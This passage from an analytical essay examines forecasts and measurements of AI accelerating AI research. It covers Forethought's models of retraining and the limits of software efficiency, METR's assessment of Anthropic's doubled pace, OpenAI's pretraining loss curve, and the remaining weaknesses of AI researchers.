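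Eth and Davidson reply in their Forethought report that companies could shorten their training runs. Suppose a company's run takes two months and its researchers make training 30 times as efficient. The company could use the whole gain to train a more capable model, or it could use a factor of three to cut the run to about 20 days and the remaining factor of ten to improve the model. During very rapid progress, a model that took months to train might be out of date before it was ready, so companies would have a strong reason to choose shorter runs.

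In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson estimated how much retraining would slow the acceleration. His central guess was that, without retraining, software efficiency would have to double about five times before the pace of progress doubled. With retraining, it would have to double six times, because the company would use one doubling to halve the length of its training runs. The acceleration would therefore take about 20% longer. In a more extreme case, where the pace would otherwise double every time efficiency did, retraining would make the acceleration take twice as long.

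That calculation assumes that training runs have been getting shorter as research sped up. Davidson also built a simple spreadsheet model of what would happen if AI took over the research suddenly, while training runs were still long. The table gives the number of months until AI becomes infinitely capable in the model.

| Efficiency doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
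|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

The cases lower in the table also start with faster progress. If the first training run takes 100 days, the explosion takes about three times as long. Davidson concluded that the explosion would be unlikely to finish within ten months unless companies had already shortened their training runs or AI could improve a lot without retraining.

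The infinities in this table depend on an assumption that Ord would reject. In the spreadsheet, the AI trains continuously, so its rounds have no minimum length. Eth and Davidson argue well that today's three-month training runs don't set a permanent speed limit, but their argument doesn't show that runs could shrink towards nothing. Training adjusts a network's weights in a long series of steps, each starting from the result of the last, so extra chips can't do all the steps at once. Davidson assumes that companies can divide the work among enough chips, and he says that retraining could slow an explosion much more if they can't.

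The length of the shortest possible round matters more than the existence of a minimum. With a minimum of one month and a doubling in every round, efficiency would rise about 4,000-fold a year. With a minimum of one hour, even a 1% gain in every round would compound to a factor of about 10^38 in a year. AI would almost certainly run out of possible improvements before then, so a one-hour minimum would hardly matter.

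### How far software could improve on fixed hardware

Progress could therefore stop because the software is about as good as the hardware allows. It could also stop sooner. Ord points out that the best possible neural network might be much worse than a kind of AI nobody has thought of, and that the data might lack information the AI needs. An AI might also become so complicated that it is hard to improve further.

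In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden tried to estimate the distance to the ceiling, and began by comparing how efficiently AI and people learn. A human brain performs roughly 10^24 operations in a lifetime of learning. They assumed that the first AI able to do all AI research would need 10^28 operations of training, making it 10,000 times less efficient than a person, though they allowed for anything from 100 to a million times. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly estimates that language models learn "very roughly" 100,000 times less efficiently than people.

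They then guessed how much better than human learning the best possible software could be.

| Possible improvement on human learning | Guessed gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Learning from much more data | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Studying only relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Using better material | 3 to 300 times |
| Escaping the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best features of different people's brains | 3 to 10 times |
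| Finding fundamentally better ways to learn | 3 to 30 times |
| Communicating better between copies | 3 to 10 times |

The largest figure comes from Chinchilla's rule for balancing the size of a network against the amount of training data. The brain has about 10^14 synapses, but at one piece of data per second, it would take in only about a billion pieces in 30 years. If the rule applied to brains, a much smaller network that learned from much more data could match the brain's performance with about 30,000 times less computation. But the brain may follow a completely different rule.

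Multiplied together, the guesses give a factor of between about 10^4 and 10^14. Davidson and Houlden lowered the top of the range to 10^10 because it seemed extremely high and they might have counted some gains twice. Adding the gap between AI and people, they put the ceiling between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude above the first AI that could do all AI research. (Each order of magnitude is a factor of ten.)

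Critics objected that these numbers are guesses. Davidson and Houlden give no reason why better ways to learn would bring a gain of 3 to 30 times instead of 3,000 or 3 million, and known physical limits hardly narrow the range. They admit that this part involves a fair amount of guesswork and that some of the gains could plausibly exceed their upper estimates, so the ceiling could be much higher than they assumed.

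The limit on improvement could also be closer. If training the first AI to automate all AI research took 10^26 operations, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models used, that training would be only 100 times less efficient than human learning, the smallest gap in the estimated range. Much of the possible improvement also depends on better data, which an AI that had surpassed people would have to create from scratch instead of copying their work. But Forethought's article on data bottlenecks notes that reinforcement learning can already produce data of superhuman quality.

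### A simulation of the whole process

Davidson and Houlden simulated software progress with fixed hardware, using their range for the ceiling. The simulation begins when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. They assumed this would immediately make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in recent years, with a median of 8. They put the returns ratio, r, between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and assumed it would fall steadily to zero as software approached the ceiling.

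With these central values, any acceleration would be mild. Experiments count for half of the research input in their model, so each doubling would at first take about 0.97 times as long as the last. If the first took a month and the ratio never changed, progress would become infinite after about 29 months instead of 15. But the falling returns would end the acceleration early. If r started at 1.2 and the ceiling was 11 orders of magnitude away, r would fall below 1 before software had improved by two orders of magnitude, and progress would then slow down.

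They measured the results in years of overall AI progress at the recent pace, and attributed half of that progress to software and half to compute. Three years of progress in one year from software alone would therefore require software to improve six times as fast as before. They estimated about a 60% chance that AI would make more than three years of progress in one year, and about a 20% chance that it would make more than ten. Even three years of progress would be a very large change, because three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT.

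Much of this result comes from the assumed initial speed-up. The last column of the table shows how likely each outcome would be if software progress jumped to its new speed and stayed there.

| Outcome | Simulation | Initial speed-up alone |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years of progress in 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years of progress in 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| At least 3 years of progress in 4 months | 41% | 21% |
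| At least 10 years of progress in 4 months | 12% | 0% |

Over a full year, feedback speeds up some simulated cases and diminishing returns slow down others, and the two effects almost cancel out. The headline figures are therefore roughly the probabilities that the initial speed-up is at least 6-fold or at least 20-fold. Feedback substantially changes only the chance of a short burst of extremely fast progress. Someone who doubts that AI will ever set off an accelerating explosion could still accept the 60% figure if they believed the guess about the initial speed-up.

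Allowing for retraining changed the one-year results by only a percentage point or two, because Davidson and Houlden assumed companies could keep shortening their training runs. Starting the simulation earlier, with AI gradually taking over the research, raised the chance of ten years of progress in one year to 32%. They think this was probably because that version assumed higher returns and a more distant ceiling. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in its exact numbers. The model also assumes that nobody pauses the research to check that new models are safe.

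### A much earlier end

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expected far less in a 2025 Epoch AI article, *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They thought that if progress depended only on researchers' effort, AI improving its own software on fixed hardware would have about an even chance of setting off an explosion. But they expected a shortage of compute for experiments to stop it, and considered an explosion through software alone unlikely. If labour could replace compute in AI research only as well as it replaces machinery in American manufacturing, the explosion would end before efficiency had risen tenfold. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a tenfold gain is only about one year of AI progress.

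Erdil and Barnett also noticed that, of the software fields they had studied, AI had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. They took this as a sign that experiments matter, though the correlation can't show whether more thinking could replace them. They added that better programming tools had already automated a lot of research work without dramatically accelerating progress. That is weaker evidence about AI that could do the whole job, because researchers still had to do everything the tools couldn't.

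They admit that the evidence is poor and that AI research might be unusual. Davidson's doubts about the manufacturing figure apply here too. But Davidson and Houlden also had no direct measurement behind their assumption that labour could replace compute well enough for progress to have no such limit. As long as the leading companies keep adding compute, it is hard to tell from their progress whether software on fixed hardware would stop accelerating after a tenfold gain or a millionfold one.

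## What has been measured since AI began doing the research

AI companies have handed more of their research to AI since 2025 but have also kept buying chips, so their results can't show what AI would achieve on fixed hardware. The results can still show whether research has become faster, which people have tried to measure in several ways.

One of the first clear cases of AI doing machine learning research came in 2025 from Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which uses Gemini models to write programs, test them and build on the best ones. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, report that AlphaEvolve made an important piece of Gemini's training code 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. That piece of code must therefore have accounted for only about a twentieth of the training time. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to schedule jobs, which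 recovered 0.7% of Google's computing power worldwide.

### What Anthropic has counted

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase, according to the company, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, engineers merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Its researchers reported a fourfold gain in productivity for March, the median guess in a poll of 130 people, but Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower.

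Anthropic tests every new model by having it speed up the same code, which trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. These speedups depend on how inefficient the original code was, so a 52-fold gain is unlikely on code that experts have already tuned.

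Claude agents have also run a whole research project for Anthropic, on whether a weak model could reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

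Choosing what to do next still seems harder for AI. Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments when a researcher was about to take a wrong turn, and Mythos Preview's suggestions beat the researchers' own choices 64% of the time. At another 127 moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The first result shows that Claude could often have saved a researcher from a detour, but not that it has better judgement than the researchers.

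### From lines of code to research

Eight times the code doesn't mean eight times the research. In July 2026, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out how much it does mean, using the same kind of Cobb-Douglas formula that economists apply to labour and compute:

U = M^β

M is the increase in code, β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI, and U is how much faster a researcher gets everything done. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, an eightfold increase in code makes them √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. This assumes AI didn't help with anything else.

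Kwa's calculated gain stays between 2.7 and 3.1 times whether coding and other work are better or worse substitutes than the formula assumes. If they are poor substitutes, researchers with fast coding tools would spend less time on code and more on whatever was holding them up. To produce eight times the code in less time, they would need to code more than 20 times as fast, which would free many hours for other work. If coding can easily replace other work, they would code nearly all day, and would need to code only four or five times as fast to produce that much.

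The bigger doubts are about the code itself. AI may help most with unimportant code, and allowing for that lowers the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI also tends to write more lines for the same job. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code per task when they could use AI. If the true factor is 1.8, Anthropic's increase in code is about 4.4-fold after adjusting for the extra lines, and the gain per researcher is about twofold. People also now ask AI for things they would not have bothered to write by hand, such as a web page for monitoring a long job.

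Kwa's best guess is that researchers are about 2.5 times as productive, though some of his colleagues think he puts too much weight on a single number. It is easy to get a lower estimate. If AI writes one and a half times as many lines of code as necessary and half the remainder is nearly worthless, the eightfold increase shrinks to 2.7-fold, and researchers are only 1.6 times as productive.

People's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up are also unreliable. The developers in the 2025 trial thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Their tools were much worse than today's, and many of the developers were new to them, but the trial is still a good reason to distrust such estimates. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff and concluded that it provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and the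 questions were too coarse.

More productive researchers still have to wait for experiments. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With the same compute, researchers who are 2.8 times as productive would speed up research by a factor of about 1.8. Doubling the pace would require them to be 3.5 times as productive.

### Improvements within an agent's reach

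These calculations treat AI as something that makes people faster, but agents also find improvements on their own. Cunningham and Shetty compare the agents to apple-picking robots that are quick and cheap but can reach only the lower branches, while people can reach the whole tree.

Suppose the tree has 100 apples, 40 of them low enough for the robot to reach. The robot picks half of the remaining low apples every month, and a person picks half of all the remaining apples every year.

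| Time | Apples picked by the robot alone | Apples picked by the person alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 20 | 6 |
| 3 months | 35 | 16 |
| 9 months | 40 | 41 |
| 2 years | 40 | 75 |

The robot is far ahead at first, but the person catches up after about nine months. A second robot wouldn't help much, because the two would only finish the same 40 apples sooner. If the person first works alone for a year, 50 apples are left, 20 of them low. A robot that clears those 20 saves the person about nine months of work. The person then carries on at the old rate, halving what's left every year. So the robot brings one jump in progress, and the pace then returns to what it was before, unless a taller robot arrives.

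The examples that Cunningham and Shetty collected fit this fairly well. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy had an agent work on the code for training a small language model. It tried about 700 changes in two days and found about 20 that helped, and together these cut the training time by around 11%. Karpathy said the changes were real and that he hadn't found them himself, but he didn't consider them groundbreaking research. In a public contest to train a copy of GPT-2 as fast as possible, entrants had cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. The best-known human contribution, the Muon optimizer, saved 21% in a single step, while two contributions from AI systems saved about 1% each.

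They judged from such cases that an agent could improve a well-studied algorithm by as much as a professional would in a week to a month. Running the agent twice wouldn't double the improvement.

That was in the spring, and AI can now solve harder problems. In mathematics, for example, it has solved much deeper ones than it had then. But Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to find pretraining relatively hard to improve, because each full-scale test of an idea is slow and expensive. They expect agents to do better with prompts and scaffolding, where a test costs almost nothing.

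The model also allows for self-improvement to accelerate, which could happen if the improvements each AI found made the next AI more capable by a larger amount every time. Whether that's possible depends on how many easy improvements people have missed, which nobody knows.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Counting code and apples measures the inputs to research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines the output, and is the most detailed outside study so far of how much AI is speeding up an AI company.

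METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the findings, adds that the staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they didn't have unrestricted access to the company's systems or its unreleased models.

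AECI is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have been rising 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from every developer lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because its models are less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models. Overall, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the old rate on well-specified tasks, but said it wouldn't be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

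METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. Taken at face value, this means AI's contribution alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. People were still running the research, and METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life".

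Most of the reasons for these judgements are secret. Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't already public, and METR reports that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the information could have helped its competitors. The redactions covered METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, so readers can't compare them with the three- to tenfold annual gain of the human era. AECI is a poor substitute for these estimates because a model's score also rises with the size of its training run.

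METR disclosed some other weaknesses. Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety work and making models more capable. One member of the METR team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. Anthropic's models also now get nearly everything right on many of the tests behind the index, which makes further progress harder to see. METR's own tests have the same problem. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

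### Other readings of the same scores

Anthropic's scores might have started rising faster for a reason that has little to do with AI doing research. Across the industry, the best models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that this was a speed-up at OpenAI. Anthropic's models did not speed up similarly until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later. Nobody thought coding agents caused the earlier speed-up, because they were hardly any use at the time.

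This is a good objection, and METR's own view that other factors mattered in late 2025 partly supports it. It would also help explain why the estimate is lower with all developers included. Epoch AI found that even the 2024 speed-up appeared on only three of four measures. It didn't appear on a programming test that gave models only five attempts and no outside tools, possibly because companies hadn't trained their models for such conditions. A break in a capability index can therefore come from a change in what companies train for. METR's redacted evidence may rule this out, but readers can't check it.

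Mythos was larger than Anthropic's earlier models, so the scores might have jumped once when it arrived and then kept rising at the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, agrees that this explanation could fit the public models alone, but not once the internal models whose scores METR published are added. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fit the scores quite well. So a jump probably explains only part of the 1.9.

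### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes two conditions for meeting it. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The automation of research must also be a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in compute or some other input.

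In a public risk report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly but "not yet by a factor of 2". METR had seen a private version, which gave a central estimate just below 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

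In early November, Anthropic wrote in its share-sale documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thought Anthropic had already met it. On 10 November Anthropic amended the documents to say that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. It added that the decision didn't rest on what it had observed from current models. The announcement is therefore partly a forecast, made by a company that can see the redacted evidence.

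### From doubled progress to tenfold researchers

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. She estimates their speedup in three steps.

The first step separates algorithms from compute. Suppose better algorithms and more compute each triple effective compute every year, so together they multiply it by nine. Doubling that pace means fitting two years' growth, a factor of 81, into one year. If compute still contributes a factor of 3, algorithms have to contribute a factor of 27, which is three years of their usual progress. Doubling the overall pace therefore requires algorithmic progress to be three times as fast. Cotra's figure is 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to between 2 and 3 because nobody knows exactly how large the speed-up is or how much of it comes from AI.

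Next she accounts for the compute used in experiments. If labour and compute matter equally, the pace of research rises only with the square root of labour. Making algorithmic progress two or three times as fast therefore takes 4 or 9 times the labour.

The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need more and more help to hold the new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months, AI must make them about ten times as productive to keep it up. This is as if each researcher had ten days to work for every calendar day, which is worth more than having ten times as many researchers. Anthropic's staff informally put their own gain at about 12 times.

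The agreement between those two numbers is weaker evidence than it looks, because staff surveys have a poor record and the calculated figure depends heavily on the weight given to labour relative to compute. The table shows the labour needed at different weights, before the last step.

| Weight of labour in research | For algorithms to improve 2 times as fast | For algorithms to improve 3 times as fast |
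|---|---|---|
| 0.55 (Greenblatt) | 3.5 times | 7.4 times |
| 0.5 (Cotra) | 4 times | 9 times |
| One third (Ho and Whitfill) | 8 times | 27 times |

If experiments are the main bottleneck, then AI has made Anthropic's researchers extremely productive, AI did not cause most of the speed-up, or Anthropic also ran many more experiments.

### The part that extra compute played

Tadepalli thinks that is what happened. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in the compute used for research. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas ready to test, and a sensible company gives them more chips to test them on.

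He uses Greenblatt's formula. If AI doubles what researchers can do and compute stays the same, research goes 2^0.55, or about 1.5, times as fast. If the company also doubles its research compute, research goes twice as fast, and AI gets 55% of the credit and compute 45%. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, reports that applying this split to METR's 80% reduces AI's share of the acceleration to 44%, with 36% due to extra research compute and 20% unexplained.

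Some of METR's interviews support him. One researcher said that people could now "spam 10 ideas" and see which worked, and another said that only ideas and compute, no longer code, were holding him back. However, extra chips may get more expensive as a company buys more or takes them from paying customers. Anthropic would then have added less compute, and AI would deserve more of the credit. Tadepalli calculates that the cost of extra compute would have to rise about 2.5 times with every doubling for AI's share to reach 80%.

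His argument concerns what Anthropic should have done rather than what it did, and the company hasn't published its research compute. That compute would have grown even without AI, and only growth beyond the old trend can explain an acceleration. But he has found a gap in what METR was able to publish.

He also suggests that METR may have credited AI with the extra experiments because they became worth running only once AI could set them up. That would be reasonable for estimating how fast Anthropic would be moving if AI had never learned to code, but not for estimating the progress of an AI on fixed hardware, which couldn't run the extra experiments. If AI's own share is 44%, it would have made Anthropic's progress about 1.4 times as fast, not 1.7. Cotra's tenfold researchers would also become unnecessary. She needed four to nine times the labour to explain the speed-up, but with labour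 and research compute rising together, two to three times the labour would produce it, at least before ideas got harder to find.

### OpenAI's loss curve

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disclosed the pretraining loss of each generation of the company's models in a post called *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes him saying that he hoped it would become a shared measure for safety standards, and that this outweighed the disadvantage of showing competitors where OpenAI stood.

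In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the loss figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5. All were tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of their training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026. Since February 2026 it has been falling by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

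Under the usual scaling laws, steady progress should make the loss curve flatten. Each doubling of effective compute removes a fixed percentage of the loss a model could still avoid, so the reductions get smaller as that remainder shrinks. A sudden steepening is therefore striking. Because loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the late arrival of reasoning models can't explain this break.

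The bend in the curve has another possible ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) notes that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026, right at the bend, as the product of two years of research coming together. OpenAI could then have solved its problems, applied two years of human ideas at once, and made its training runs much bigger in quick succession. gw doesn't insist that this happened, but thinks any other explanation has to be better than this one. That seems right, because the loss figures alone can't separate better algorithms from bigger training runs, and they cover less than a year after the bend.

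According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR noted on 5 December that two capability indices show no break in trend to match the sudden fall in OpenAI's loss. METR tentatively attributes the mismatch to differences in how much models gain from writing out more text before answering. Earlier OpenAI models also showed a mismatch. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o for capability with about the same loss.

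The evidence from the two companies doesn't match. Anthropic's capability scores began rising faster in late 2025. At OpenAI, the loss began falling faster a few months later, without a matching change in capability. AI research assistants may have caused both changes, but each also has a plausible explanation that doesn't involve them. OpenAI itself describes AI's big contribution as still to come. Pachocki thinks AI could help bring a burst of advances in training methods as early as 2027.

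### Where the models still fall short as researchers

In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude could match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but still fell well short when it had to choose the goals itself. People were still better at deciding which problems mattered, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach.

Benchmarks of agents on optimization problems support the same conclusion. Cunningham and Shetty cite several in which agents sped up code without discovering any new algorithms. One of the largest gains in one benchmark, a 142-fold speed-up, came from replacing ordinary Python code with calls to an existing fast library. Karpathy found his agents "cagey" when an idea was open-ended.

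One would expect these habits from an AI that finds the easy improvements. They also fit Anthropic's finding that its models rarely improve on a researcher's good decisions. Anthropic argues that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, so weak judgement might matter less than it seems to. But someone still has to decide which experiments are worth the compute, and for now people mostly make those decisions.

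This is also a reason to be cautious about capability indices. Lorica notes that much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and agents perform best on such tasks. Anthropic's scores could rise twice as fast while its models' usefulness in research rises more slowly.

### A faster pace and a rising pace

METR's chart has one slope before October 2025 and a steeper one after it. Even if AI caused the whole difference, a faster pace isn't the same as a pace that keeps rising. Suppose a company's index gained 15 points a year, then 30 in the first year after AI began to help. At least three things could happen next.

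| | First year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boost wears off | 30 points | 15 points | 15 points |
| The pace stays doubled | 30 points | 30 points | 30 points |
| The pace doubles every year | 30 points | 60 points | 120 points |

The first row is what the apple-picking model predicts if no better agents arrive. Cotra considers the third row a reasonable default. If researchers are now ten times as productive, they will build better models sooner, and those models will make them more productive again. On that assumption, a simple extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. METR reported no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next twelve months, although Anthropic redacted the details. Forecasters who expected much less have already been wrong once. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3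 times for 2026.

The middle row, where the pace stays doubled, is harder to sustain than it seems. Research effort was growing about threefold a year before AI made much difference, and that only kept algorithms improving at a steady rate. To keep them improving twice as fast, effort has to grow ninefold a year. If staff and compute still triple effort each year, AI has to triple it again each year. If a company's pace stayed exactly doubled for several years, the AI doing its research would be improving very quickly, even though the company's chart showed a straight line.

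It would also be hard to tell separate jumps from a smooth acceleration. Companies now release models so often that, as Cunningham and Shetty point out, each new agent can start on the next branch almost as soon as the last has finished its own. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that new data may not settle the argument, because people who disagree about how AI research works will read the same data differently. Anthropic's index should still be informative. On dprkay's reading of METR's chart, it has lately been rising by about 29 points a year. A gain of around 29 points in the year to October 2027 would mean that the pace had held, and a gain of 50 or 60 would be the first direct evidence that the pace was still rising.
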